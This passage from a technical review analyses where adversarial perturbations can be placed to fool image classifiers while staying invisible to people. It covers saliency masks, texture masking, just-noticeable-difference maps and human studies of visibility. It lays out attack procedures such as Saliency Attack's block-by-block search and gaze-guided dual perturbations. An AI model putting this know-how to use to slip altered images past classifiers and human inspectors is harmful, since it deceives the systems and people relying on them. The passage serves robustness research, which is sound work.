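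The missed changes were fairly large. The central ones altered about 4% of the pixels by an average colour distance of 104 on the 0 to 255 scale. On a picture of 640 by 480 pixels, that is an l2 norm of about 46 on the 0 to 1 scale, or about six times the standard ImageNet limit after allowing for the larger picture. Yet people who were looking straight at a change missed it more than 40% of the time. This is weak evidence about whether they would have noticed anything odd in the altered picture alone. Someone who has never seen the original has no reason to find a moved railing odd, but may think that grain on a railing looks wrong.

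Interest may also matter less for some kinds of change. In *Task-specific modulation of memory for object features in natural scenes*, people detected changes to central objects more often than changes to marginal ones, but the difference was smaller for colour changes. This suggests caution about perturbations that tint an area, though the colour changes in that study may have been more conspicuous.

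### Whether a change attracts attention

Putting a perturbation in a quiet background doesn't hide it if it draws people's eyes. According to *Attentive and Pre-Attentive Processes in Change Detection and Identification*, when one picture replaces another with no gap, a change often seems to "pop out", and the eyes normally turn to it by reflex. People can miss a change that happens very slowly or at the same time as many others. The key-press experiment falls between these cases, because each step was small and some perturbations changed the whole image at once.

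A single altered image has no such flicker, so only the look of the perturbation can attract the eye. Gatys, Kümmerer and colleagues (2017), in *Guiding human gaze with convolutional neural networks*, showed that editing a picture can redirect people's gaze. They trained a network to alter photographs so that the gaze model DeepGaze would predict more or fewer fixations on a chosen object, then tracked the eyes of people viewing the results. On average, the edits raised the probability of looking at the object by 43% or lowered it by 22%. In one photograph, people became 86% more likely to look at an elephant in the foreground.

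Those edits could visibly change the picture, so they don't show that a barely visible perturbation attracts the eye. When Gatys and colleagues adjusted the pixels directly, the gaze model predicted whatever gaze pattern they chose, but people couldn't tell the picture from the original and had no reason to look anywhere new. Because a perturbation can fool the gaze model as well as the classifier, an attacker or researcher who uses such a model to find unattended areas should apply it to the original image.

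A bright blotch on an empty sky will probably attract the eye, while a perturbation far below the visibility threshold probably won't. Near the threshold, whether people notice a perturbation likely depends on how long they look. Someone who glances at the animal in a photo may never look at the sky, but someone searching for alterations will eventually look there and see the perturbation with the sharpest part of their vision.

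### How texture hides a change

Masking works because the visibility of a change in contrast depends partly on its size relative to the contrast already present. An extra 5 levels of variation stand out on a uniform wall but add little to gravel whose pixels already vary by 50. The effect is strongest when the change resembles the texture in scale and orientation. Fine fur therefore hides fine grain well, but it hides a smooth tint less well because the tint is much coarser than the hairs.

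A single clean edge usually hides small changes less well than a texture of the same contrast, because people can easily see where a regular edge should run and a few stray pixels beside it look out of place. This makes it harder to predict how well a face will hide changes. An animal's eye may have a smooth iris, a sharp pupil outline and dense fur around it, all within a few dozen pixels, so knowing that the whole area is salient isn't enough to tell how much masking it offers.

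### Calculating a tolerance for each pixel

A just-noticeable-difference map uses these ideas to estimate, for every pixel, how large a change can be before people see it. Such a map is useful for altering an image without visible damage, as in watermarking. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes watermarking as embedding information that people can't perceive but algorithms can reliably detect.

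A simple map takes three steps:

1. Luminance adaptation sets a tolerance from the brightness around the pixel. The example below uses the formula from *GreedyFool* given earlier.
2. Contrast masking sets a second tolerance from how much the surrounding pixels vary. In this example, assume one level of tolerance for every 8 levels of local variation.
3. The map combines the two. The simplest way is to keep the larger one. Another is to add them and subtract part of the smaller, because the two effects overlap.

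The table applies these steps to three invented pixels, using the larger tolerance for each. The last column shows a change of 8 levels divided by the tolerance, so a result above 1 predicts that people will see the change.

| Pixel | Brightness | Local variation | Brightness tolerance | Texture tolerance | Final tolerance | Change of 8 levels ÷ tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | 127 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
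| Fur | 127 | 80 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Dark pupil | 32 | 8 | 11.5 | 1 | 11.5 | 0.7 |

The same 8-level change would be visible on the plain background but not on the fur or the pupil. However, the prediction treats each pixel separately. If the whole pupil became 8 levels lighter, people might notice the change even though no single pixel exceeded its tolerance.

Nothing in this map depends on where people look. One way to include attention is to lower the tolerance in places people are likely to attend to. Dividing the fur's tolerance by Pestilli and Carrasco's ratio of 1.23 reduces it from 10 levels to about 8.1, still far above the background's 3. Attention would have to increase sensitivity more than threefold to make the fur a worse hiding place than the background. A map can also raise the tolerance with distance from where the viewer is looking. This could make a much larger difference,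 judging by how sharply detection fell with distance in O'Regan and colleagues' experiment, but the map will soon be out of date if the viewer's eyes move.

Another approach, common in research on image quality, leaves the tolerances unchanged and gives errors in salient places more weight in the total. It assumes that people mind these errors more, not that they see them more easily. A distortion on a face may annoy viewers more than the same distortion on a wall, even if both are obvious.

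The evidence from adversarial images is mixed on whether such weighting helps. The visual saliency-based index matched the order of Fezza and colleagues' ratings slightly better than structural similarity did, but its linear correlation with them was lower. The two metrics differ in more than their use of salience, so these results don't isolate the effect of the weights. Isolating it requires calculating the same metric with and without the weights and comparing both versions with the same ratings. Recorded fixations would be better than predicted ones, because errors in the gaze model could hide a real benefit.

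Models often predict that people will look at high-contrast areas, where masking by texture can also be strong. A metric that gives those areas more weight without allowing for masking could penalise changes that nobody can see.

### Predictions for placement

For a perturbation of fixed strength and pattern, these findings suggest the following:

| | Smooth area | Textured area |
|---|---|---|
| Attended | Easiest to see | Uncertain: attention helps, masking hinders |
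| Unattended | Easy to see once someone looks there, but easy to miss in a glance | Hardest to see |

Predictions are clear in two cases, when attention and texture both make a change easier to see or both make it harder. A change to a plain forehead should be easy to notice, and one in the undergrowth behind an animal should be hard. In a smooth area that people aren't attending to, such as open sky, noticing a change depends mainly on how long they look. An inspector with time to search should find it, while a casual viewer may not.

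Areas that are both attended and textured matter most for attacks on animal faces, but the evidence about them is the least certain. Zuiderbaan and colleagues varied importance and the contrast of the change, but not the texture underneath it. Sen and colleagues' comparison on the cat can't separate the effects of attention and texture either. The measured effects of covert attention, mostly between 1.1 and 1.6, are probably too small to cancel strong masking. A textured face may therefore hide a perturbation better than a plain background if the viewer looks closely at both. If the viewer looks only at the face, the background could hide it better, because sensitivity falls away from the centre of gaze.

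## Attacks confined to salient regions and scored by image metrics

Vision research doesn't settle whether a textured face is a good place to hide a perturbation. Several attack designers have targeted the main object of the picture anyway, arguing that the classifier is most sensitive there, so a smaller change is enough to fool it. In *Saliency Attack*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) base an attack on this idea and report far lower distortion scores than for attacks that change the whole image.

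### Why the object might need less change

As the weighted-sum example showed, an attack confined to one region is nearly as effective as an attack on the whole image only if the network depends heavily on that region. Experiments are needed to determine whether real classifiers depend this heavily on the main object.

*Local Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with a photograph of a husky. The network ResNet50 labelled the photograph correctly with 51.82% confidence, and with 66.04% confidence after the background was removed. Given only the background, the network labelled it "sulphur-crested cockatoo". This single example shows which part of the picture the network needs to recognise a husky, but a small change may have the most effect in a different part.

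Other work tests the effect of the changes themselves. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that the part of a perturbation belonging to the object's contour fools networks significantly better than the part in the background. *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2020) likewise reports that changes to the background are "less useful" than changes to the salient object. *SAIF* (2022) describes an attack that changes only a small number of pixels. When the attack aimed to make the network mistake one kind of animal for another, the changes were mainly on the face, though this observation is based on looking at examples.

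Dai and colleagues extend this idea by assuming that an attacker can keep narrowing the search to find ever smaller areas with more influence per pixel. They base this on earlier studies of what networks respond to, in which a dog's face mattered more than the rest of the dog, and the ears and eyes seemed to matter more than the rest of the face.

Some designers also argue from human vision. Zhou (2022), in *Object-Attentional Untargeted Adversarial Attack*, points out that objects generally have more edges and more complex texture than smooth parts of a picture, so small changes to them should be harder to see. Xiang and colleagues similarly object that whole-image attacks disturb smooth backgrounds. This effect, called masking, depends on the photograph. In a picture of a white swan on a gravel bank, changes would be harder to see in the gravel than on the swan.

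### Choosing the region

An attacker who knows the network's weights can compute a model saliency map and change the image only where the map is bright. Xiang and colleagues use Grad-CAM, which starts from the coarse grids produced by a network's last convolutional layer. Each grid records where in the picture one feature appears. For a given label, Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly, on average, the label's score responds to the grid's values. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The positions with the highest totals count most towards the label.

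Many attackers can't see inside the network, though. In a black-box attack, they can only submit images (queries) and read the output. Xiang and colleagues therefore draw the map from a different, publicly available network. They found that the maps of four well-known networks overlapped greatly, so a map from one should roughly fit another. They also use the substitute network to prepare a first perturbation inside the mapped area, then adjust it by querying the target. They report that this made the attack 1.68 to 5.16 times as query-efficient as existing ones, but query efficiency doesn't measure how visible the perturbation is.

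A change can be visible even when it is on the object. According to Xiang and colleagues, an earlier attack that altered random foreground pixels tended to produce visible noise because it set them all to the same value, such as pure white. Dong and colleagues instead divide the salient region into superpixels, which are small patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and apply the same change throughout each patch. This might make the perturbation harder to see, since Sen and colleagues' participants tolerated smooth changes better than grain, unless the borders between patches become noticeable.

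Dai and colleagues use a salient-object detector, the Pyramid Feature Attention network, instead of a substitute network. The detector needs only the photograph and gives each pixel a saliency score from 0 to 1. The attack may change only pixels that score at least 0.1. These pixels form a mask that covers about a third of the picture on average and outlines whole objects, including parts that people rarely look at.

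The exact outline of the salient region hardly affects the results. In his doctoral thesis, *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images*, Dai (2026) repeated the attack with a second detector and with score limits from 0.025 to 0.3, and the average distortion stayed between 11.9 and 12.9. The masks sometimes differed, but all those shown as examples included critical parts such as a dog's face.

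### Searching from large blocks to small ones

Saliency Attack either leaves a pixel value alone or moves it up or down by a fixed 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is 12.75 levels. What the search has to find is where to make the changes and in which direction:

1. The attacker divides a 256 by 256 image into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and keeps the parts that lie inside the mask.
2. For each block, the attacker tries raising all its values and then lowering them, and records which does more to close the gap between the score of the correct label and that of the strongest wrong one.
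3. The attacker applies the change to the block with the largest effect, provided that it improves on the best result so far.
4. The attacker splits that block into four, tries reversing the change in each quarter, and pursues any reversal that helps into smaller and smaller blocks, down to single pixels.
5. When no further reversal helps, the attacker moves on to the next-best block. If going through all the blocks isn't enough, the search starts again with blocks half the size.

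The search stops when the network returns a wrong label or the queries run out. It is slow to start because a mask covering a third of the image contains the equivalent of about 90 blocks, and trying both directions on each takes around 180 queries before the first change is final.

Reversing part of a block doesn't reduce the number of changed pixels. That number stays small because the search starts from a clean image, tries the most influential blocks first and stops early. Reversals also put raised values next to lowered ones, with a difference of 25.5 levels between neighbours. Such a border could be easier to see than an evenly lightened block, but the l2 norm is the same for both.

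### Results at 3,000 queries

Dai and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared their method with existing black-box attacks, including Parsimonious and Square, and ran those two again with changes allowed only inside the mask. Their main score is most apparent distortion, the metric that best matched Fezza and colleagues' ratings. Lower values mean less visible damage, and Dai and colleagues treat changes that score 30 or less as imperceptible. The table gives the results for a limit of 3,000 queries per image.

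| Attack | Fooled the network | Fooled it with distortion of 30 or less | Pixels changed | l2 norm | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious, whole image | 92.4% | 14.7% | 100% | 22.17 | 51.80 |
| Parsimonious, inside the mask | 88.9% | 11.4% | 35.5% | 13.54 | 45.31 |
| Square, whole image | 98.3% | 2.7% | 99.0% | 25.34 | 57.29 |
| Square, inside the mask | 87.5% | 20.3% | 34.5% | 14.71 | 38.56 |
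| Saliency Attack | 84.3% | 79.8% | 2.9% | 3.44 | 12.07 |

The mask cut the l2 norm of the Parsimonious attack by 39% because it reduced the area attacked, and a mask of the same size anywhere in the image would have had the same effect. The attack changes every value it is allowed to change by 0.05. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values, so the norm for the whole image is 0.05 × √196,608, or 22.17, for any photograph. The norm scales with the square root of the number of values changed, so changing 35.5% of them gives 22.17 × √0.355, or about 13.2, which is close to the reported 13.54.

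The same calculation for the Square attack predicts 15.0, close to the reported 14.71. However, its norms aren't directly comparable with the others, because this attack seems to have run on larger images. If each value changes by at most 0.05, a perturbation of a 256 by 256 image can't have an l2 norm above 22.17, but one of the norms for this attack is 25.34.

Saliency Attack's norm is also low because the attack changes only a small area. If the change were spread evenly over the image, a norm of 3.44 would mean about 2 levels per value, the same as under the standard ImageNet limit. Instead, the attack changes roughly 1,900 pixels by 12.75 levels each.

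Distortion scores are more informative than the l2 norm here because they account for brightness and texture. The mask lowered the mean score for both existing attacks, but for Parsimonious it also reduced the share of attempts that fooled the network with a distortion of 30 or less, from 14.7% to 11.4%. The drop in successes would have reduced this share only to 14.1% if the same proportion of successes had stayed under the cut-off. The mean can improve while the share falls if the worst images get better and images near the cut-off get worse. Dai and colleagues' comparison of individual images is consistent with this, since the mask improved the distortion score for 68.1% of the Parsimonious examples and 94.3% of the Square ones.

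Dai's thesis reports the same contrast on ResNet50, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The mask lowered the share from 13.9% to 8.7% for Parsimonious and raised it from 1.6% to 22.3% for Square. Dai suggests that the mask adds less to Parsimonious because that attack already searches for influential places, while Square picks its places at random. This would explain a small benefit but not a loss. Parsimonious may need a busier pattern when it has less room, and that pattern may add more distortion than the smaller area removes.

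Saliency Attack's results also depend on the network. At 10,000 queries on Inception v3, its mean distortion was 12.62 and 85.8% of attempts succeeded under the cut-off. On ResNet50, with the same number of queries, mean distortion was 24.53 and 67.3% of attempts succeeded under the cut-off.

### What the mask adds to the search

Saliency Attack differs from the older attacks in both its mask and its search, so the results above can't show how much each contributes. Dai and colleagues therefore ran their search on 1,000 photographs under three conditions: inside the mask, anywhere in the image, and only outside the mask.

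| Where the search could make changes | Average queries | Fooled the network | Fooled it with distortion of 30 or less | Pixels changed | l2 norm | Mean distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salient region | 1,958 | 93.6% | 86.2% | 3.8% | 3.71 | 12.88 |
| Anywhere | 2,563 | 95.5% | 79.6% | 4.2% | 3.84 | 16.35 |
| Non-salient region | 3,128 | 78.2% | 57.0% | 6.5% | 4.94 | 21.58 |

Most of the improvement comes from the search. Without a mask, it reached an l2 norm of 3.84 and a mean distortion of 16.35, compared with 22.17 and about 52 for the Parsimonious attack. Adding the mask then lowered the norm by only 0.13 and the distortion by about 3.5. Counted in this order, the search accounts for 99% of the total reduction in l2 and about 90% of the reduction in distortion. The order matters because a mask applied to the Parsimonious attack achieves nearly half the l2 reduction by itself.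 But an attacker whose search already changes few pixels gains little in l2 from adding a mask.

Without the mask, the norm was 3.5% higher but the distortion was 27% higher. Dai and colleagues report that the searches with and without the mask found the same or almost the same perturbation in many cases, so the gap probably comes from the remaining photographs. In those, the unrestricted search may have changed smooth background, where the metric gives changes more weight. If so, this part of the mask's benefit supports Zhou's argument about texture more than the argument about the classifier's sensitivity.

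The clearest support for the sensitivity argument comes from the search confined to the background. It had nearly twice as much area available, yet it fooled the network less often, used 60% more queries and changed 71% more pixels. When unrestricted, the search also tended to settle on the object. For this network and this method, then, an attack on the object needs less change. The exact size of the advantage is uncertain because Dai and colleagues don't say whether their averages include failed attacks. If they don't, the background figures omit many of the hardest photographs and understate the difference.

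An attack can have a low distortion score because it fails on difficult images. Dai and colleagues also tried a simpler greedy search inside the mask. Its mean distortion was 12.87, almost the same as the full method's, but it fooled the network on only 56.0% of photographs. With blocks of 16 pixels instead of 32, its distortion fell to 4.84 and its success rate to 35.4%. The full method is therefore better mainly because it succeeds on more photographs at about the same distortion.

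### From a distortion score to what people see

Dai and colleagues report no study with observers, so their claim that the perturbations are imperceptible depends on the cut-off score of 30. They chose it by using another method, Boundary Attack, to make altered images with scores of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10, and comparing them with the originals by eye. They judged 30 to be "roughly enough". But Boundary Attack leaves coarse texture in the picture, whereas Saliency Attack changes small blocks and leaves everything else untouched, so the blocks may still be visible at a score where the texture seems to disappear.

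The ranking of the attacks doesn't depend on that exact cut-off. Dai and colleagues also compared them at cut-offs of 20 and 40, and Saliency Attack led at most query counts. But all of these comparisons use the same metric, which ignores where people look. Fezza and colleagues tested that metric only on attacks that could cover the whole image.

The paper's own standard for imperceptibility gives only limited support for avoiding the background. Distortion there averaged 21.58, well under the cut-off of 30. About 73% of the background attacks that fooled the network met the cut-off and so would count as imperceptible, compared with 92% of those in the salient region.

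Confining an existing attack to a mask also leaves the change on the object as strong as before. The Parsimonious attack moves every value on a dog's face by 12.75 levels with or without the mask. The mask improves only the background, so a person who looks only at the dog would see the same damage. Saliency Attack damages less of the dog, but the remaining changes are just as strong. Sen and colleagues' median thresholds were 6 levels for a large square on the panda and 35 for a small rectangle on the cat. Saliency Attack changes more pixels than the rectangle contains but fewer than the square, so 12.75 levels could be above or below the threshold.

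The ablation supports Dai and colleagues' approach. An attacker has to fool the classifier, so perturbations should be compared at equal success rates. At the ablation's nearly equal rates, the l2 norm in the salient region was about 75% of the norm in the background.

Whether that saving is large enough depends on how much more easily people see changes on the object. For the cat, the median threshold around the eyes was about 60% of the threshold for scattered pixels. If changes to salient objects were that much easier to see than changes to backgrounds, a perturbation on the object with 75% of the norm would still be more visible than one on the background. With the smaller effects of covert attention, such as Pestilli and Carrasco's ratio of 1.23, the object would hide the attack slightly better, even before allowing for its texture. Neither calculation is a prediction, because Sen and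 colleagues changed the amplitude of a fixed number of values, while the saving here comes from changing fewer pixels, and a whole dog isn't equivalent to a cat's eyes.

Other claims of this kind also need checking with observers. *CAMERAS* (2021), which introduces a method for mapping model saliency, reports that confining projected gradient descent to the important areas "drastically reduces visual perceptibility" while fooling the network as often. Its evidence for this is a figure with example images, and the fixed limit of 12 levels per value raises the same problem as Dai and colleagues' masks.

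Optimising a perceptual metric directly raises a similar problem. *Multi-layer noise reshaping and perceptual optimization for effective adversarial attack of images* (2023) proposes redistributing an attack's noise according to each region's sensitivity, while keeping the same success rate. The method uses structural similarity as its guide, which penalises noise less in textured areas whether or not people look there. Moving noise onto an animal's face could therefore improve the score even if attention made the noise easier to notice.

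In his thesis, Dai describes human evaluation as "a more reliable way" to assess imperceptibility, but he still relies on metrics in the chapter on Saliency Attack. *IAP*, the 2025 patch attack described earlier, uses a Grad-CAM map, and human viewers noticed it far less often than a rival, but the rival was a different attack, so the difference can't be credited to placement. To isolate placement, researchers would need to run the same search on the same photographs, both inside and outside the salient region, and have people judge both sets of images. Dai and colleagues already produced images of this kind in their ablation.

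## Attacks that use the background or textured areas, and how people judged them

Dai and colleagues put their changes on the main object because the classifier is most sensitive there. Other designers choose locations based on what viewers are likely to notice. Some leave the object almost untouched and put most of the perturbation in the background, where they expect people to pay less attention. Others put it in textured areas, whether on the object or in the background.

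### Large changes in the background

Tong and colleagues set separate limits for the foreground and the background. They argue that a visible change arouses more suspicion in the part of a picture that people attend to, so an attacker can afford a much larger change elsewhere. Their dual-perturbation attack looks for the perturbation η that makes this sum as large as possible:

L(x + η) + λ × S(x + η)

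L is the network's error, S is a foreground score, and λ sets how much the score matters. The norms of the foreground and background parts of η have separate limits. At each step, the attacker adjusts the two parts separately, brings each back within its limit, and merges them.

The gaze model DeepGaze II determines both the foreground and the score S. The foreground consists of the pixels whose predicted fixation value is above the midpoint between the image's lowest and highest values, and it typically covers 50 to 60% of the picture. S is the share of predicted fixations that land in the foreground after the perturbation is added. Making the background eye-catching lowers S, so the attack avoids doing so whenever λ is above zero.

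The main experiments used ten ImageNet classes, with l2 limits of 2 for the foreground and 20 for the background. If the foreground covers 55% of a 224 by 224 image, these limits allow a typical change of about 1.8 levels per value in the foreground and about 20 in the background. Sen and colleagues' median participant noticed an attack on the panda at 4 levels, so most people would probably see the background change if they looked there. That is compatible with the attack's aim of being unsuspicious rather than invisible. Viewers might mistake the noise for camera grain, although a camera would put grain on the foreground too.

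A network trained to resist ordinary perturbations with an l2 norm of 2 classified fewer than 10% of the altered images correctly. But the attack's total norm can reach √(2² + 20²), or 20.1, about ten times the norm used in training. A whole-image attack with that total norm would be at least as strong, so the low accuracy is not evidence that the background is an especially good place to attack.

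Training on dual perturbations improved accuracy against them by up to 40%. The training used λ = 0, which switches off the foreground score, so the network learned to withstand large background changes whether or not they would attract the eye. Tong and colleagues judged from example images that the retrained network depended less on the background, which would give an attacker less to gain by changing it.

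In tests with different values of λ, the attack's foreground score was above 0.9 in most cases. Raising λ increased the score further, especially in attacks on networks trained to resist perturbations, and moderate values of λ reduced the attack's effectiveness only slightly.

This test is partly circular because it used DeepGaze II to define the foreground as the area with the most predicted fixations, to compute the score that the attack was designed to raise, and to measure the outcome. The attack also adjusts pixels directly to raise the score. When Gatys and colleagues did this with a related model, the model predicted new gaze patterns that people had no reason to follow. A higher foreground score may therefore mean only that the attack fooled the gaze model.

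Neither the paper nor its appendices report a test with people. The closest they come is an illustration using a photograph of bears. Changes of up to 40 levels in the background leave the bears easy to recognise, while changes up to the same limit on the bears make the picture more ambiguous. This supports allowing larger changes in the background if the goal is to preserve the true label, but it doesn't show that people would find the noisy background unsuspicious.

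### Recorded gaze and ratings of naturalness

Researchers have recorded people's gaze for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker alters a real object, for example by painting a pattern on a car that makes a network misread it. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 such attacks. The papers on 20 of them claimed the result looked natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 offered no experiment to support the claim.

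Li and colleagues used a driving simulator to produce 2,688 images of cars. The cars were unpainted, had harmless paintwork, or carried one of five attack patterns, and the images varied in lighting, background, distance and camera angle. Each of 126 participants judged 320 images. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds while an eye tracker recorded their gaze, then rated its naturalness from 1 to 5. They had no original to compare it with, so the task was closer to spotting something suspicious than to detecting a faint change.

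The patterns weren't hard to distinguish from ordinary cars. The unaltered car averaged 3.93, and even the most natural-looking attack averaged only 2.77.

People rated attacks as less natural when their gaze was more concentrated and when more of it fell on the car. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could make a pattern look more natural by guiding the eye away from it. But they didn't manipulate gaze, so people may instead have stared at a pattern because it already looked strange.

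Distance could also explain the link between how natural a car looked and how much people looked at it. Cars farther from the camera looked more natural, and they also cover less of the image, so people will tend to look at them less even if their patterns are just as conspicuous. Each gaze test covered only one factor, so the tests don't rule this out.

One of the five attacks, DAS, is designed to evade human attention. Li and colleagues found no distinctive gaze behaviour for it, with an average p-value of 0.967 in comparisons with the other attacks. This result doesn't support the idea that the design directs people's gaze elsewhere, though a high p-value doesn't prove that people looked at all the patterns in the same way. The result is also a reason to check Tong and colleagues' predicted fixations against real ones.

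All five attacks altered the car, so the study can't show whether the same pattern would look more natural in the background. It does show that what a pattern depicts affects how natural it looks. Some of the attacks start from an ordinary picture and disguise the perturbation as part of it. Replacing the original picture with one of a cat raised the naturalness ratings of three attacks by 5% to 8%.

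Image metrics predicted these ratings poorly. Structural similarity had a rank correlation of 0.46 with them, compared with 0.94 in Fezza and colleagues' study of pixel perturbations, and LPIPS had a correlation of only 0.11. Both metrics measure how much an image differs from the original, but a car with a large, plausible decoration can differ a lot without looking suspicious. A good score on either metric is therefore weak evidence for the kind of claim Tong and colleagues make.

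### Changes confined to complex areas

Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, put changes where the picture was already complex and tested the results on people. They explicitly rejected the idea of hiding changes where an observer might not care to look.

They start with the basic iterative method, which repeatedly changes every pixel value by a small step in the direction that helps the attack. They multiply each step by a strength map, which gives every pixel a number from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full step).

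The map can take almost any shape. Göpfert and colleagues first tried cloudy random patterns unrelated to the picture's content. An attack with an average map value of 0.43 took 14 steps to make the network more than 99% certain of a wrong label. An average of 0.14 took 17 steps, and 0.04 took 86. Attacks can therefore succeed in a small part of a picture, but extra steps change the affected pixels more, which tends to make the changes more visible.

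They use local entropy to find complex areas. For each pixel, they convert the neighbourhood to greyscale, sort its values into bins, and calculate −Σ p log p, where p is the share of values in each bin. A uniform patch scores 0, and the score rises as more shades appear in more equal shares. For the human study, they attacked only pixels that scored above 4.2. That threshold corresponds to about 18 equally common shades if the logarithm is base 2, but they don't state the base.

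Entropy only roughly measures how well an area hides noise, because it doesn't depend on how the shades are arranged. A smooth gradient scores as high as gravel with the same shades in the same proportions, although the gravel would hide fine noise much better. Göpfert and colleagues noticed that their attack left some visible artefacts around pronounced edges, where many shades can also occur without much texture.

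The researchers chose 80 ImageNet photographs, four from each of 20 classes, and attacked Inception v3 with both the basic method and the entropy-based version. Both attacks had to make the network 99% certain of the same wrong label. Each of 35 participants saw 240 pairs of images, in which every original appeared once beside itself, once beside the image from the basic attack and once beside the image from the entropy-based attack. Each pair stayed on screen for five seconds, and participants then had unlimited time to answer "identical" or "different".

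Participants almost always recognised identical pairs. On average, they mistook fewer than half of the pairs with the basic attack for identical ones, but more than half of those with the entropy-based attack. The paper shows the percentages only in a box plot, but it reports an effect size of about 2.29, meaning the average gap between the two attacks was 2.29 standard deviations. If this is the standard deviation of the differences within each participant, and those differences followed a bell curve, about 99% of people would find the entropy-based attack harder to see.

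Although the entropy-based attack was harder to see, participants called its images identical to their originals significantly less often than they did pairs that really were identical. This contradicts Göpfert and colleagues' conclusion that people do not perceive these images as different from the originals. Participants rarely called identical pairs different, so the extra "different" answers must mostly come from changes that they saw.

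This is still unusually direct evidence about placement, because the two attacks used the same photographs, network, update rule and standard of success, and differed only in which pixels they could change. The result shows that leaving smooth areas unchanged can make a perturbation less visible, even though the attack must then fool the network by changing only the remaining pixels.

The human study by Göpfert and colleagues doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing complex areas, because the entropy-based attack also changed fewer pixels. Separating the two effects would require a control attack that changes the same number of pixels in randomly chosen places. The cloudy random maps could have provided this control, but the human study didn't include them. Göpfert and colleagues also don't report the l2 norms of the two attacks, so the comparison matches them on success but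 not on perturbation size.

The study also didn't vary salience. Göpfert and colleagues use entropy as a stand-in for visual interest. They reason that a change will stay hidden if it doesn't draw the eye to places that were dull before, but they didn't track people's gaze to check this. In a photograph of a furry dog against the sky, the map would select the dog, which people would probably look at. In the earlier example of a swan on gravel, it would select mostly background. The average result combines both kinds of picture, so it can't show whether attention made the changes easier to see.

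Quan, Guo and Srivastava (2021), in *Towards Imperceptible Query-limited Adversarial Attacks with Perceptual Feature Fidelity Loss*, try to avoid the problem with edges. They use a filter that responds when brightness changes sharply in some direction. Pixels with a weak response count as smooth. Pixels with a strong response count as texture if many of their neighbours also have strong responses, and as edges if few do. The attack then minimises an l2 norm that weights each type separately, so a change of the same size can be penalised more on a smooth wall than on grass.

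Quan and colleagues illustrate the idea by adding the same amount of noise to one photograph in two ways, with a typical change of about 27 levels per value in both. They judge the noise to be obvious when it is spread at random and unnoticeable when it follows the picture's own features. The comparison controls for the amount of noise, but it uses only one picture and relies on their own judgement.

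They used metrics to measure many images. The table gives results for two existing black-box attacks on the network ResNet-50 after 12,000 queries. Each attack minimises either the ordinary l2 norm or the weighted one.

| Attack | Norm minimised | Structural similarity | Peak signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignOPT | Ordinary l2 | 0.66 | 29.31 dB |
| SignOPT | Weighted l2 | 0.83 | 29.55 dB |
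| HSJA | Ordinary l2 | 0.55 | 26.99 dB |
| HSJA | Weighted l2 | 0.80 | 25.07 dB |

For SignOPT, the weights improved structural similarity while the perturbation stayed almost the same size. For HSJA, similarity improved although the signal-to-noise ratio fell by 1.92 decibels, so the l2 norm rose by about 25%. An attacker who judged by l2 alone would have chosen the more noticeable version, if structural similarity correctly predicts what people notice. But structural similarity is designed to penalise noise less in textured areas, so these scores aren't independent evidence. Göpfert and colleagues' participants provide better evidence that avoiding smooth areas helps.

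### Placement and pattern in an invisible patch

The patch attack in *IAP* combines both strategies by placing its patch where the network is sensitive and texture can hide a change. The patch is a square of 84 by 84 pixels, which covers 14% of the image. For every possible position, the attack multiplies each pixel's value on a Grad-CAM map by a tolerance based on local variation, then adds up the products inside the square. It chooses the position with the highest total, so it can pick a textured area over a smoother one that matters more to the network. For example, a hypothetical pixel with a Grad-CAM value of 0.5 and a tolerance of 4 would score 2.0, while one with a Grad-CAM value of 0.9 and a tolerance of 2 would score 1.8.

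The tolerance depends on the variation between horizontal neighbours or between vertical neighbours, whichever is smaller. This keeps the patch away from some clean edges. Along a vertical edge, brightness changes sharply from left to right but hardly at all from top to bottom, so the smaller variation is close to zero. Textures such as gravel vary in both directions, but so does a diagonal edge, so the formula treats diagonal edges much like texture.

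After choosing where to place the patch, the attack multiplies a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor at each step, which makes the pixel lighter or darker without changing its hue. For example, a pixel with values of 200, 100 and 50 might become 220, 110 and 55. The attack also takes larger steps where the tolerance is higher, so the texture map affects the pattern inside the patch as well as the patch's position.

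The researchers argue that people barely notice changes in the brightness of a base colour. That fits poorly with Sen and colleagues' results for scattered pixels on the panda, where people noticed changes to all three colours at about half the amplitude needed for changes to red alone. The rule may instead work because shading often varies more than hue within a natural texture, so a slightly darker hair blends in more easily than a green one.

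In the human study described earlier, participants detected 4.2% of the new patches (about 12 correct answers out of 280) and 94.5% of those from MPGD (about 265 out of 280). MPGD is ordinary projected gradient descent confined to a patch. Of the 28 participants, 82% were already familiar with adversarial examples. The difference in visibility is too large to be due to chance in such a small group, but the attacks used different update rules, and only MPGD was limited to changing each value by at most 16 levels. It is also unclear whether the two attacks put their patches in the same places.

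Another test in *IAP* helps separate the effect of the patch's placement from that of its pattern, though it uses metrics instead of human judges. The researchers replaced their update rule with Adam, a standard optimisation method that changes each colour separately. The table compares the results on one network and includes MPGD's for reference. The local scores cover only the patch.

| Attack | Fooled the network | Structural similarity, patch only | Structural similarity, whole image | LPIPS, patch only |
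|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack with its own update rule | 99.4% | 0.970 | 0.994 | 0.070 |
| New attack with Adam | 100% | 0.130 | 0.867 | 0.662 |
| MPGD | 70.5% | 0.800 | 0.940 | 0.200 |

The version with Adam damaged the patch much more than MPGD did, so choosing a good position is not enough to hide an attack. The researchers attribute most of the imperceptibility to the update rule. Their penalty for visible distortion raised the patch's structural similarity only slightly, from 0.943 with the penalty's weight set to zero to 0.946 at the best setting.

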